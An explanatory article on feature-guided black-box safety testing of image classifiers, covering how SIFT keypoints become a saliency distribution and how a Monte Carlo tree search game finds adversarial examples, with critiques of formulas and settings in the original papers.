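# Testing image classifiers by perturbing features found with SIFT

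## What does it mean to perturb a feature of an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "seven". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled example pictures. A network that is highly accurate on ordinary photographs can still mislabel a photograph when someone alters it slightly. Some methods of searching for these alterations first find distinctive places in the picture, then concentrate their changes there. They usually find these places with SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), a 1999 algorithm that locates and describes distinctive points in an image without a neural network. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) built a testing method on SIFT in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

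### Labels and errors

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has one brightness value in a greyscale image and three in a colour image, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale the values so that 0 is the darkest and 1 the brightest. The network receives them as one list, which has 784 numbers for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32.

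The network outputs a second, shorter list with one number for each possible label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that a final step called softmax usually converts the network's raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the label with the highest value is the answer. People often read these values as probabilities and call the highest one the network's confidence, although networks also give wrong labels with high confidence.

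An adversarial example is an input that the network labels wrongly even though it is close to one the network labels correctly. Let N(x) be the label that the network N gives to an image x, and suppose that this label is correct. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example within distance d if x′ is at most d from x and N(x′) differs from N(x). This definition compares only the network's two labels, but it works as a test for errors because the correct label should not change when d is small enough. That assumption fails when d is large, since x′ might then be a picture of something else.

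In an untargeted search, the tester looks for an error with any wrong label. A targeted search is for a wrong label that the tester chooses in advance. For example, someone testing a traffic-light classifier may care far more about red lights labeled green than about red lights labeled as no light at all. The targeted task is harder, and its difficulty varies with the label. Carlini and Wagner therefore report their attacks for a randomly chosen wrong label, for the easiest one and for the hardest one. Wicker and colleagues define safety both as the absence of any adversarial example within distance d and as the absence of one with a particular label.

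### Measuring the size of a change

"Close" needs a number. The literature mostly takes it from four distances, which summarise the differences between two images in different ways:

- L0 counts how many values differ, whatever the size of each difference.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the differences.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each difference, add the squares and take the square root.
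- L-infinity is the single largest difference.

A strip of four grey pixels might have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Change A raises the first pixel to 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Change B lowers the third pixel by 0.2 and raises the others by 0.2, which gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Distance from the original | Change A (one pixel, by 0.8) | Change B (four pixels, by 0.2 each) |
|---|---|---|
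| L0 | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Change B is four times as large as change A under L0, the same size under L1, and smaller under L2 and L-infinity. A search that minimises L0 will therefore tend to make a few drastic changes, while one that minimises L-infinity will tend to make faint changes all over the picture.

Some attacks change many pixels slightly, and others change a few pixels a lot. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. With the usual 256 brightness levels, this changes a pixel by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. No viewer could see the change, though it may affect every pixel in the image. In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues set each selected pixel to the top or bottom of its range, so L0 can stay very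 low while L-infinity comes close to 1. A viewer may well notice the resulting dots but will still recognise the object.

Wicker and colleagues use "severity" to mean the distance between the original image and the adversarial example found. They point out that a severity value means little unless one knows which distance was used, and they see no principled way to prefer one of the four. Carlini and Wagner also decline to choose, because none of these distances perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

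L0 is also ambiguous because it can count either pixels or dimensions. A pixel is one position in the image, while a dimension is one channel value at that position, so a colour pixel has three dimensions. Turning a dark red pixel white changes one pixel but up to three dimensions. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels differs, whereas Wicker and colleagues count dimensions. In comparing their results, Wicker and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner's average of 5.8 pixels for small colour images corresponds to between 5.8 and 17.4 dimensions. The two counts are the same for greyscale images.

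### What the tester can see

How a tester can search depends on how much of the network they can inspect. In the standard vocabulary, set out in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), white-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A tester who knows the parameters can calculate gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small increase in each input value. Carlini and Wagner assume this access, and most of the well-known attacks of that period follow gradients up or down.

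A tester with black-box access can only submit images and see the classifier's output. NIST divides black-box attacks into those that use the confidence values and those that use only the final label. The method of Wicker and colleagues is black-box, and in principle it needs only the label, because each trial run ends when the label changes in the required way or when the image differs too much from the original.

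Grey-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box access. NIST uses the term broadly, so a tester might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), which extends the SIFT-guided method, uses "grey-box" more narrowly for a way of extracting features. The tester measures how sensitive the network's output is to each input dimension, then groups the dimensions by that sensitivity. The narrower sense is the relevant one for feature-guided tests.

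### Three things called feature perturbation

Researchers use phrases such as "manipulating features" for three different operations, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

A feature-guided test uses features to choose where to change an image, then changes pixel values there. The SIFT-based method of Wicker and colleagues works this way. It converts the points that SIFT returns, called keypoints, into a saliency distribution, which gives each pixel a probability of being chosen. The search then selects a keypoint, uses the distribution to select a pixel, and makes that pixel brighter or darker. It never shifts a corner or softens an edge as a unit. Because keypoints alone may leave parts of the image uncovered, Wicker and colleagues spread the probability outwards from each one in a bell-shaped curve, so a distant pixel can still be chosen, though this is unlikely. Their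 abstract describes the search as "manipulating the features", by which it means changing pixels selected with the help of features.

Another operation confines the change to one part of the image. Wu and colleagues divide all the dimensions of an image into groups that do not overlap, call each group a feature, and require every move to stay inside the feature selected for it. Their example, which uses invented numbers, is a photograph of a cat divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. If changes may fall anywhere, two pixels are enough to cause an error. If all the changes must stay within one feature, an error takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. A tester can therefore ask how much protection there would be if an opponent could change only the grass. SIFT can supply the groups here too, as can measured sensitivity or a method that clusters pixels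 of similar colour. The groups need not match anything that a person would name.

A semantic test changes a property that a person would name, such as the colour of a car or the weather in a street scene. In *SeFaR* (2026), a recent example, users supply the concepts to vary, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can work from a written description, produces the altered pictures. The four distances are of little help with such changes. Rain or a new coat of paint alters thousands of pixels at once, so the new picture is far from the original by most of these measures even when its correct label is obviously the same. The tester needs some other reason to believe that the label still holds. This is easy when a car changes from red to blue, but harder when fog thickens around it, because at some point the car is no longer visible.

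### SIFT finds keypoints, not objects

Wicker and colleagues introduce SIFT as an "object detection" technique, and Wu and colleagues repeat this misleading description. SIFT detects keypoints, small areas that stand out from their surroundings, and records a numerical description of the image around each one. Lowe (1999), in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, did design the algorithm for recognising objects, but recognition happens in later stages that compare keypoints across images.

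Those stages need data that a single photograph does not contain. In *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, Lowe (2004) first extracts keypoints from reference pictures of known objects and stores them in a database. The system compares each keypoint of a new picture with the stored ones and looks for groups of at least three matches that agree on the object and its position, size and orientation. It reports an object only if the group passes a geometric check and a test of how probable the match is. Without the database and the matching, the output is a set of unlabeled points.

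Lowe gives a figure of about 2,000 such points for a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels, and in a cluttered scene many of them lie on the background. The SIFT-guided test uses only each keypoint's position, size and response strength, which reflects how persistently the point shows up as the algorithm blurs and shrinks the image. The test doesn't locate the object first, and these values don't distinguish a traffic light from the tree behind it, so it will target strong keypoints in the branches just as it does those on the lamp housing.

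### Why let features guide the search

Wicker and colleagues wanted a test for people who cannot look inside the network, or who would rather not depend on what they find there because the parameters may change as the network learns from new data. Without gradients, such a tester has an enormous number of pixel combinations to choose from. An image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 positions, and there are more than 10<sup>18</sup> ways to pick just five of them. One known workaround is to query the network many times, train a substitute network on its outputs, and attack the substitute with white-box methods, hoping that the same images will fool the original. SIFT needs only the image, so a tester can run it before querying the network and begin with a short list of promising places to probe.

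Wicker and colleagues consider those places promising partly on intuition. They reason that if any visual system mistakes one object for another, the structure and composition of the image must have contributed to the mistake, and that SIFT reliably locates structure. They also draw on earlier findings about transfer. An adversarial example made for one network often works on another, yet one study found that the gradients of different networks point in unrelated directions. Wicker and colleagues conjecture from this that examples which transfer may depend more on the image than on any particular network. If so, a method that starts from the image has a chance of finding them.

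Wicker and colleagues also describe SIFT as a reasonable proxy for human perception, citing a computer-vision textbook rather than an experiment of their own. Even if it is, a network may depend on quite different parts of a picture from those a person would notice. They accept this, and write that it would be imprudent to assume that SIFT and every neural network pick out the same features. The keypoints are only a starting guess, and the search moves between them according to how the network responds.

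## How does SIFT turn an image into places to probe?

SIFT finds keypoints through a fixed series of calculations on an image's brightness. It involves no training or random choices, so the same image always yields the same keypoints. In his 2004 paper, Lowe divides the process into four stages: finding candidate points, refining their positions and discarding unreliable ones, assigning each remaining point an orientation, and describing its surroundings in numbers. A tester who only wants places to probe needs the first two stages and almost nothing from the last two.

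### Finding spots of every size

A distinctive point may be a speck two pixels wide or a headlamp that fills a quarter of the picture. To find both, SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve, the Gaussian, whose width is its standard deviation σ. A pixel x columns and y rows away from the centre gets the weight

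G(x, y, σ) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

A larger σ averages over a wider area and wipes out larger details.

Lowe starts with σ = 1.6 pixels and multiplies it by about 1.26 at each step, so that σ doubles every three steps. He calls each doubling an octave. Each octave needs six blurred images, with σ running from 1.6 to about 5.1 in the first, because SIFT compares each blur level with the levels on either side. To find larger details, SIFT takes the image with σ = 3.2, keeps every second pixel in each row and column, and repeats the process on this smaller image. This takes much less computation than blurring the full-sized image further.

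SIFT then subtracts neighbouring blurred images from each other. If L(x, y, σ) is the image after blurring and k is the factor 1.26, the result is

D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

The difference of Gaussians, D, is the difference between two copies of the image, one blurred more widely than the other. On a blank wall the two copies have the same value, so D is zero. At the centre of a bright spot their values differ because the wider blur spreads the light further. The difference is largest when the blur width σ is close to the width of the spot.

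An example is a soft white spot on a black background, with a peak brightness of 1 and a bell-shaped profile whose standard deviation is 3.6 pixels. At its centre, the magnitude of D is about 0.07 for σ = 1.6, 0.115 for σ = 3.2 and 0.07 again for σ = 6.4. It is largest at σ = 3.2, so SIFT records 3.2 as the scale of the keypoint. A keypoint therefore has a size as well as a position, and the size reflects how large the spot is.

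To locate such peaks, the algorithm compares each point in each difference image with 26 neighbours: the eight around it in the same image, nine in the image with less blur and nine in the one with more. A point becomes a candidate only if its value is higher than all 26 or lower than all 26, so the algorithm can find both dark spots on a light background and light spots on a dark one. Most points fail after a few comparisons, so the check takes little computation.

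### Discarding weak and badly placed points

Many candidates are unreliable because slight noise would erase or move them. Lowe first fits a smooth quadratic function to the values around each candidate and takes the function's peak as the keypoint's true position and scale, which may lie between pixels. The size of D at this peak measures the keypoint's contrast. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, he drops every candidate whose contrast is below 0.03. The white spot has a contrast of 0.115, well above this threshold. The same spot with a peak brightness of 0.2 would have a contrast of only 0.023, so SIFT would drop it.

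Straight edges need a separate check. The difference of Gaussians is strong all along the side of a door frame, but one point on that side looks much like the next, so a little noise can slide the peak up or down. Such a peak curves sharply across the edge and hardly at all along it. Lowe measures both curvatures with H, a two-by-two matrix of second derivatives of D, and keeps the point only if

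Tr(H)² / Det(H) < (r + 1)² / r, with r = 10

The trace Tr(H) is proportional to the sum of the two curvatures, and the determinant Det(H) is proportional to their product. The constants cancel in the ratio Tr(H)²/Det(H), which equals 4 when the curvatures are the same and 12.1 when one is ten times the other. SIFT discards points where the ratio is higher than 12.1.

In Lowe's example, a photograph of 233 by 189 pixels has 832 candidate keypoints. The contrast check reduces these to 729, and the edge check reduces them to 536. The remaining keypoints tend to be blobs, corners and the ends of lines, so a tester who starts from them will rarely begin halfway along a straight edge, even if that edge is important to the object's shape.

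The surviving points are fairly stable. Lowe tested his 1999 version on 20 images. After he added 10% pixel noise, it found 90% of the keypoints again at the expected place and scale. It still found 79% when he combined the noise with rotation, shrinking, stretching and changes of brightness and contrast. A tester should therefore get much the same list of places from two photographs of the same scene.

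### Orientation and the 128 numbers

To recognise objects, software must be able to tell keypoints apart, which requires more than their positions and sizes. SIFT measures the gradients around each keypoint, meaning the direction and steepness of the change in brightness at each nearby pixel. It sorts the directions into 36 bins of 10 degrees, giving more weight to gradients that are steeper or closer to the keypoint, and uses the direction with the highest total as the keypoint's orientation. If another peak reaches 80% of the highest, SIFT creates a second keypoint at the same place with that orientation. Lowe reports that this happens at about 15% of points.

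The algorithm then describes the neighbourhood relative to the orientation. It takes 16 by 16 gradient samples, divides them into a 4 by 4 grid of regions, and adds up the gradients in each region by direction, using eight directions. The resulting 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers form the descriptor. Scaling the descriptor to a fixed length cancels changes in contrast, and adding a constant brightness to the picture doesn't change the gradients. The descriptor in Lowe's 1999 version had 160 numbers, from two levels of blur.

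Wicker and colleagues keep only four values: the position (x and y), the size s and the response strength r. Orientation can still affect their test indirectly, because a place with two orientations is listed twice. Unless the software merges the duplicates, that place gets twice the weight that its strength alone would give it.

Their account of SIFT also departs from Lowe's in the appendix to the extended version of their paper:

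| | Appendix of Wicker and colleagues | Lowe (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a keypoint | Magnitude of the gradient at the keypoint | Standard deviation of the blur at which the keypoint appears |
| The 128 numbers | 128 descriptors that include size, response strength and orientation | One descriptor with 128 entries, all of them sums of gradients |
| Response strength | Persistence across octaves and scales | No value of this name; the nearest is the contrast, the size of D at the peak |

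Lowe's definition of size must be the right one here, because Wicker and colleagues go on to use size as a width in pixels, and a gradient magnitude is a change in brightness per pixel. The error probably did not harm their experiments, because their program takes its keypoints from OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, rather than calculating them from the description in the appendix. The documentation of their software, *SafeCV*, also lists keypoints and descriptors as separate inputs, which matches Lowe's account.

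### From keypoints to probabilities

The bell-shaped curve that Wicker and colleagues place on each keypoint is a Gaussian, centred on the keypoint's position and as wide as its size. For keypoint i, the probability of choosing the pixel in column u and row v is proportional to

G<sub>i</sub>(u, v) = exp(−[(u − x<sub>i</sub>)² + (v − y<sub>i</sub>)²] / 2s<sub>i</sub>²) / (2πs<sub>i</sub>²)

A small keypoint concentrates the probing on a few pixels, and a large one spreads it over a wide patch. The paper's text describes the size s as the variance of the Gaussian, but the formula squares s, which makes it the standard deviation. A keypoint of size 4 therefore has a standard deviation of 4 pixels under the formula but 2 pixels under the text, so the patch it covers has four times the area under the formula.

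Each keypoint also gets a weight equal to its share of the total response:

φ<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> / (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>)

where n is the number of keypoints. With three keypoints of strength 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted sum of all the Gaussians is the saliency distribution:

S(u, v) = φ<sub>1</sub>G<sub>1</sub>(u, v) + φ<sub>2</sub>G<sub>2</sub>(u, v) + … + φ<sub>n</sub>G<sub>n</sub>(u, v)

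Statisticians call a weighted sum of this kind a Gaussian mixture.

### A product where there should be a sum

Wicker and colleagues call their distribution a mixture, but in both the conference and extended versions of the paper, their formula multiplies the weighted Gaussians instead of adding them. Implementing the formula as printed would produce a very different test.

An example with a single row of pixels shows why. One keypoint is at position 3, with size 1 and weight 0.75, and another is at position 8, with size 2 and weight 0.25. The table gives each formula's value at four positions, after rescaling the product so that its values add up to 1, as probabilities must.

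| Position | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (keypoint) | 0.301 | 0.239 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.446 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| 8 (keypoint) | 0.050 | 0.00002 |

The sum has a tall peak at 3 and a low, broad one at 8. The product has a single peak at 4, where there is no keypoint, and is nearly zero at 8. A product is large only where every factor is reasonably large, so it peaks between the keypoints. The weights also multiply the whole product by a constant, which rescaling removes, so the response strengths would have no influence on the test.

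The product gets narrower with more keypoints. If n keypoints all have size s, the product is a Gaussian around their average position with a standard deviation of s divided by the square root of n. For the 536 keypoints in Lowe's photograph and a size of 4 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.17 pixels. Nearly every probe would hit the same pixel or one next to it, near the middle of the picture.

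The product sign is almost certainly a misprint for a summation sign. In one illustration, Wicker and colleagues changed 2,172 pixels of a single image, far more than the narrow distribution produced by a product could supply. In their appendix, they also describe drawing a keypoint according to its weight and then drawing a pixel from that keypoint's own Gaussian. Over many draws, this procedure gives exactly the weighted sum.

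Even with the sign corrected, the formula is not quite right, because the paper defines separate distributions for the horizontal and vertical positions and describes them as independent. That is true of a single Gaussian but not of a mixture. Suppose an image has two equally strong keypoints, one near the top left corner and one near the bottom right. If the program draws the column and the row independently, half of its probes will combine the column of one keypoint with the row of the other and land near the top right or bottom left corner, where SIFT found nothing. Drawing the keypoint first avoids this error too, since the column and the row then come from the same Gaussian.

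### Dividing the image into separate features

Overlapping Gaussians are useful for suggesting where a tester should look, but they cannot confine an opponent to one part of the image, because every Gaussian gives some probability to every pixel. To confine the opponent, Wu and colleagues use features with hard borders in their program DeepGame. They define these features as a partition, meaning that the features cover the whole image without overlapping.

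SIFT keypoints can be used to partition an image. The definition leaves open how to divide the pixels among the keypoints, and a simple rule is to give each pixel to the keypoint whose weighted Gaussian is highest there. In the row with keypoints at 3 and 8, the pixels up to position 5 would go to one keypoint and the rest to the other. A weaker keypoint with a wider Gaussian will still get the pixels far from both centres.

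The grey-box approach instead groups dimensions by the network's measured sensitivity to them. Unlike SIFT features, these groups are specific to the network, but they take more computation to find. If the tester measures sensitivity by altering one dimension at a time, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries and a colour image of 112 by 112 takes 37,632, all before the search begins. The groups may also be scattered across the image. Two sensitive pixels in opposite corners can belong to the same "feature", and the red and blue values of one pixel can belong to different ones, so a result about such a feature is hard to relate to a part of the scene.

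Image segmentation gives the pieces that are easiest to interpret. Some methods group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small patches called superpixels, and others try to outline whole objects such as a cat or a tree. Wu and colleagues note that researchers already use superpixels as features when trying to explain a network's decisions. They say DeepGame can work with segmentation after simple adaptations, but their own experiments use SIFT and sensitivity.

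| Source of the partition | Needs the network? | What the pieces are like |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT keypoints | No | Zones around distinctive points |
| Measured sensitivity | Yes | Dimensions of similar influence, possibly far apart |
| Superpixels or object outlines | No, though object outlines may need a separate segmentation program | Connected patches, sometimes whole objects |

Any result about a feature's strength depends on both the network and how the image is divided. Dividing the same image differently can make a weak spot look like part of a strong feature, or the reverse.

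### Small and smooth images

SIFT works best on large, detailed photographs, but much of the research on adversarial examples uses tiny images. Two standard collections are MNIST, with handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, with colour pictures at 32 by 32. Lowe gives a figure of 2,000 keypoints for a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels, which is one for every 125 pixels, and his smaller photograph has one for every 82. At those densities, an MNIST digit would have between 6 and 10 keypoints and a CIFAR-10 picture between 8 and 12. These estimates are rough, since the number depends heavily on the content, and a digit is mostly blank background.

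Lowe partly deals with the shortage by first doubling the width and height of every image. This preserves the finest details, which the initial blur would otherwise destroy, and raises the number of stable keypoints almost fourfold. He found no significant further improvement from a larger factor. *SafeCV* nevertheless has a setting that enlarges images under 50 by 50 pixels, which include those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, by an amount the user chooses to get a good saliency distribution. The program then has to convert the keypoints back to the original scale. If the image was enlarged fourfold in each direction, a keypoint at column 60 and row 44 with size 8 belongs at column 15 and row 11 with size 2. Enlargement can bring out faint structure, but it adds no new structure because it only fills in values between existing pixels.

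The same documentation lists a single constant as the variance of the saliency distribution, whereas the formula in the paper takes a separate width from each keypoint. The documentation does not explain how the two are related. This matters most for small images, where the width determines how much of the picture the probes can reach. Suppose that SIFT finds one keypoint of size 2 in an MNIST digit. About 95% of the probes will land within five pixels of it, an area covering roughly a tenth of the image. A pixel ten steps away is about 270,000 times less likely to be chosen than the one at the centre. A search of ordinary length would never visit most of the pixels, even though the Gaussian gives each of them some chance of being chosen. Anyone trying to reproduce the original results would need to know the enlargement factor and the constant. They may also have to repair the program, because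 a programmer who later published a modified copy reports that the original code did not run.

Large images can cause the same difficulty if they are smooth. Fog, clear sky and out-of-focus backgrounds rarely reach the contrast threshold. Under Lowe's settings, SIFT keeps the soft spot with a standard deviation of 3.6 pixels only if it is brighter than its surroundings by at least about 0.26 of the full range from black to white. An image without enough contrast anywhere has no keypoints. Its weights are then undefined, because the formula divides by the total response, which is zero.

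A network can still be unsafe on an image in which SIFT finds no keypoints. Wicker and colleagues observe that a few well-placed white pixels can make a network respond as if some structure were present where there is none, and a blank area has plenty of room for such pixels. In their appendix, they suggest dividing the input into regular blocks instead of using keypoints, and letting the search learn which blocks matter. They intend this mainly for networks that process something other than images. The search can start from random weights, but it will then take longer to find a good strategy. Dividing an MNIST digit into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would give 49 blocks that cover the whole image.

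Partitions have the same problem, although they always cover the whole image. If SIFT finds only two keypoints on a digit, the partition has two features, and one of them may combine the tip of a pen stroke with most of the black background. If changing that feature causes an error, either part could be responsible. With a single keypoint, the only feature is the whole image, so confining an opponent to it does not restrict them. Choosing dimensions by sensitivity avoids this problem, because a tester can measure and rank the dimensions of a blank image as easily as those of a detailed one. A regular grid also avoids it and needs no access to the network, but its layout does not depend on what the picture shows.

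## How does the search find a misclassification?

The keypoints suggest where to change the image, but the search must still choose which pixels to change, in what order, and whether to make them brighter or darker. Wicker and colleagues treat these choices as moves in a two-player game, with the program playing both sides. Player I picks a keypoint, then player II picks pixels near it and raises or lowers their values. They take turns until the network gives a wrong label or the image is too far from the original. Because the two decisions are separate, a tester can vary how player II behaves to find out how much an error depends on changing exactly the right pixels.

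### States, moves and the end of play

Let x be the original image and d the largest distance that the tester allows. On player I's turn, the state of the game is an image within distance d of x. On player II's turn, the state also includes the keypoint that player I has just picked. Player II's move is a pair (X, i), where X is a set of dimensions and i is a plus or a minus sign. A plus adds a fixed amount τ to the image's value in each dimension in X and a minus subtracts it, but no value can go below 0 or above 1.

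The experiments use a simpler version in which each move changes one pixel, setting all its channels to 1 or to 0. Player II therefore has 784 × 2 = 1,568 possible moves on an MNIST digit and 25,088 on a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels.

Play ends at an image x′ if the network gives it a wrong label of the kind the tester is looking for, or if x′ is more than d away from x. Player II can avoid both conditions forever by repeatedly brightening and darkening the same pixel, although Wicker and colleagues state that every endless sequence of moves must eventually meet one of them. Random play will eventually leave such a loop, but a player II who wants to avoid errors could stay in it. A limit on the number of moves would prevent this.

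The formal rules also let player II change any pixel, however far from the chosen keypoint. Only the saliency distribution keeps the changes near the keypoint, and it applies only when the program draws pixels at random. If player II knew that changing a particular pixel would change the classification, it could change that pixel whichever keypoint player I had picked.

### One over severity

When play ends at x′, the reward is

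R = 1 / ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the severity, measured with whichever distance the tester has chosen. Under L0, an error after 2 changed dimensions earns 0.5, one after 8 earns 0.125 and one after 20 earns 0.05. If play has not ended, the value of a state is the average value of the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely the players are to move to each. Player I tries to maximise the value of the original image.

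The same reward formula applies when play ends because the image's distance exceeds d, even if the label is still correct. With d = 20, a misclassified image at distance 20 gets a reward of 0.05, and a correctly classified one at distance 21 gets 0.048. Because these rewards are so close, the program has to check the label before it reports a result.

Near misses also get no extra reward. A sequence of changes that lowers the network's confidence in the correct label from 99% to 51% gets no more reward than one that leaves it at 99%, if both go beyond d at the same distance. The search can therefore work without confidence values, but it leaves useful information unused when the network does supply them.

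### Cooperator, adversary or chance

Player II can behave in three ways. As a cooperator, it picks the pixels that lead to the misclassified image closest to the original. As an adversary, it picks the pixels that make the game end as far from the original as possible. It can also act as chance, which Wicker and colleagues call "nature", by drawing pixels from the saliency distribution and choosing at random whether to brighten or darken them.

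Suppose player I can pick one of two keypoints, K1 and K2, and player II then has three possible moves, each leading to an error at a known distance.

| | Distances player II can reach | With a cooperator | With an adversary | Mean reward if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 2, 6 or 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.256 |
| K2 | 4, 5 or 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.206 |

If player II cooperates, player I picks K1 and play ends at distance 2. If player II is an adversary, K1 would lead to distance 10, so player I picks K2 and play ends at distance 6. Wicker and colleagues call the range between these two results the severity interval, here 2 to 6. A narrow interval means that the exact pixels hardly matter once player I has chosen a good keypoint, while a wide one means that the nearest error depends on a few precise changes.

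Against chance, player I picks K1 because its mean reward is higher, even though its average distance is 6 and K2's is 5. The reward is one over severity, so short distances raise the mean enough for one lucky outcome to make up for two poor ones. Wicker and colleagues write that the severity under chance always lies within the interval. The mean reward does lie between the rewards at the two ends, 1/2 and 1/6, but a single run might fall outside the interval because chance can end play at distance 10.

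The upper end of the interval can be hard to interpret because an adversary may be able to keep changing pixels that don't affect the network's output until the image is more than d from the original. The game then ends without a misclassification, and the upper end mostly reflects the tester's choice of d. Wicker and colleagues use a cooperative player II in all their experiments and report no severity intervals.

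With a cooperator, the game is a single-player search, since both players have the same goal. In DeepGame, Wu and colleagues keep the cooperator and the adversary but omit the chance player. They also record the distance instead of its reciprocal, so a lower number is better for player I.

### Too many images to check

Wicker and colleagues prove that player I can play perfectly without random choices and without remembering how the current image came about, so a perfect strategy is a table with one keypoint for each possible image. An exact method can find this table in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, but if each turn offers P choices and play can last h turns, the number of states is on the order of P<sup>h</sup>. Wicker and colleagues estimate this as roughly 50,000<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>470</sup>) for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled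 photographs, and 1,000<sup>20</sup> (10<sup>60</sup>) for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Both estimates are rough. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 50,176 positions, so the first estimate leaves out the choice between brighter and darker. A hundred turns is also too few for some examples in the appendix, where four adversarial examples for VGG16, an ImageNet network, took between 113 and 287 changes.

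However, these estimates count the same image many times, because changing pixel a and then pixel b gives the same picture as changing b and then a. Ignoring the order of changes reduces 10<sup>470</sup> to about 10<sup>312</sup> for 100 changes, and 10<sup>60</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>41</sup> for the small images. A computer that classified a billion images per second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to check all the small ones. Exact methods such as value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of every state, would therefore take too long.

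### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search explores only a tiny part of the game. It stores that part as a tree, with the original image at the root and a branch for each move it has tried. Each node stores the total reward r from all the trials that passed through it and the number n of those trials. The search repeats a cycle of four steps.

In the first step, selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it compares the children, meaning the nodes one move further on, and follows the one with the best score. It stops at a leaf, a node whose children are not yet in the tree.

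The second step, expansion, adds new nodes below the leaf. Wicker and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their pseudocode, the program adds all the leaf's children and tries each one. In their appendix, it draws a single child using the keypoint weights and adds only that one. The difference is large when player II has 25,088 possible moves. The program took about 0.3 seconds for each traffic-light image of that size, which is hardly enough time to try every child once, so the experiments probably used the version in the appendix.

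In the next step, simulation, the program plays at random from the new node until play ends. This is usually called a playout. At each turn, the program picks a keypoint with probability proportional to its response strength, then draws a pixel and a direction at random. Player II is therefore cooperative only inside the stored tree. The program does not add the images from the playout to the tree.

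The last step, backpropagation, adds the playout's reward and one visit to every node on the path, up to and including the root. Suppose a keypoint's node has r = 1.75 and n = 14, and a new playout through it ends in an error at distance 8. The reward is 0.125, so r becomes 1.875 and n becomes 15.

These updates gradually replace the starting weights from SIFT. If a weak keypoint keeps leading to nearby errors, the search visits it more often than it would have based on response strength alone. In one illustration, Wicker and colleagues steer the same photograph towards the labels "crane", "fountain", "castle" and "bell", and the favoured keypoints differ slightly between labels.

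After a set time or number of cycles, the program commits to a move by making the child of the root with the highest mean reward r/n the new root. For an adversary's move it chooses the child with the lowest mean reward instead, and for a chance move it draws a child at random. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so the trials below an adversary's move still favour high rewards for both players. The averages therefore do not describe a player II who remains adversarial throughout the game.

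Wicker and colleagues report a limit of 20 seconds for the whole search and 60 seconds for each committed move. They probably swapped the two, since they also give a timeout of one minute per image. A 60-second search with 20 seconds per move would allow about three committed moves. That is too few to produce the adversarial examples the program returned for MNIST, which differ from the originals by 14.1 pixels on average. Those images must come from the playouts, with the program keeping the best one it finds.

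### Choosing which branch to explore

During selection, the program has to weigh branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed the standard solution in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). They treat the children of a node like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and apply a rule from the study of such machines called the upper confidence bound. In the version that Wicker and colleagues use, the score of child j is

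r̄<sub>j</sub> + √(2 ln n / n<sub>j</sub>)

where r̄<sub>j</sub> is the child's mean reward, n<sub>j</sub> is its number of visits, and n is the number of visits to its parent. The second part, the exploration term, is large for a child with few visits and shrinks as the visits add up. It also grows slowly with n, so the program returns to a neglected child eventually.

In this example, the parent has had 20 visits:

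| Child | Visits | Mean reward | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.125 | 0.632 | 0.757 |
| B | 5 | 0.100 | 1.095 | 1.195 |

The program explores B next, although A has led to nearer errors. The rewards have almost no effect on this choice. If every playout through B had a reward of zero, B would still score 1.095 and be chosen.

The exploration term is this large because the rule allows for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. For independent rewards in that range, the probability that a child's true mean is above its score is at most 1/n<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 160,000 after 20 visits. When errors need many changes, a reward of one over severity covers only a small part of the range. If all the rewards lie between 0.05 and 0.2, an average can be off by at most 0.15, yet B gets a bonus of 1.095.

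As a result, the search learns slowly. If the mean rewards of A and B don't change, A will have received only about 57% of the visits after 1,000 trials. The rule works much better when a single change can cause an error, because the reward for that change is 1 on a greyscale image and at least 1/3 on a colour one.

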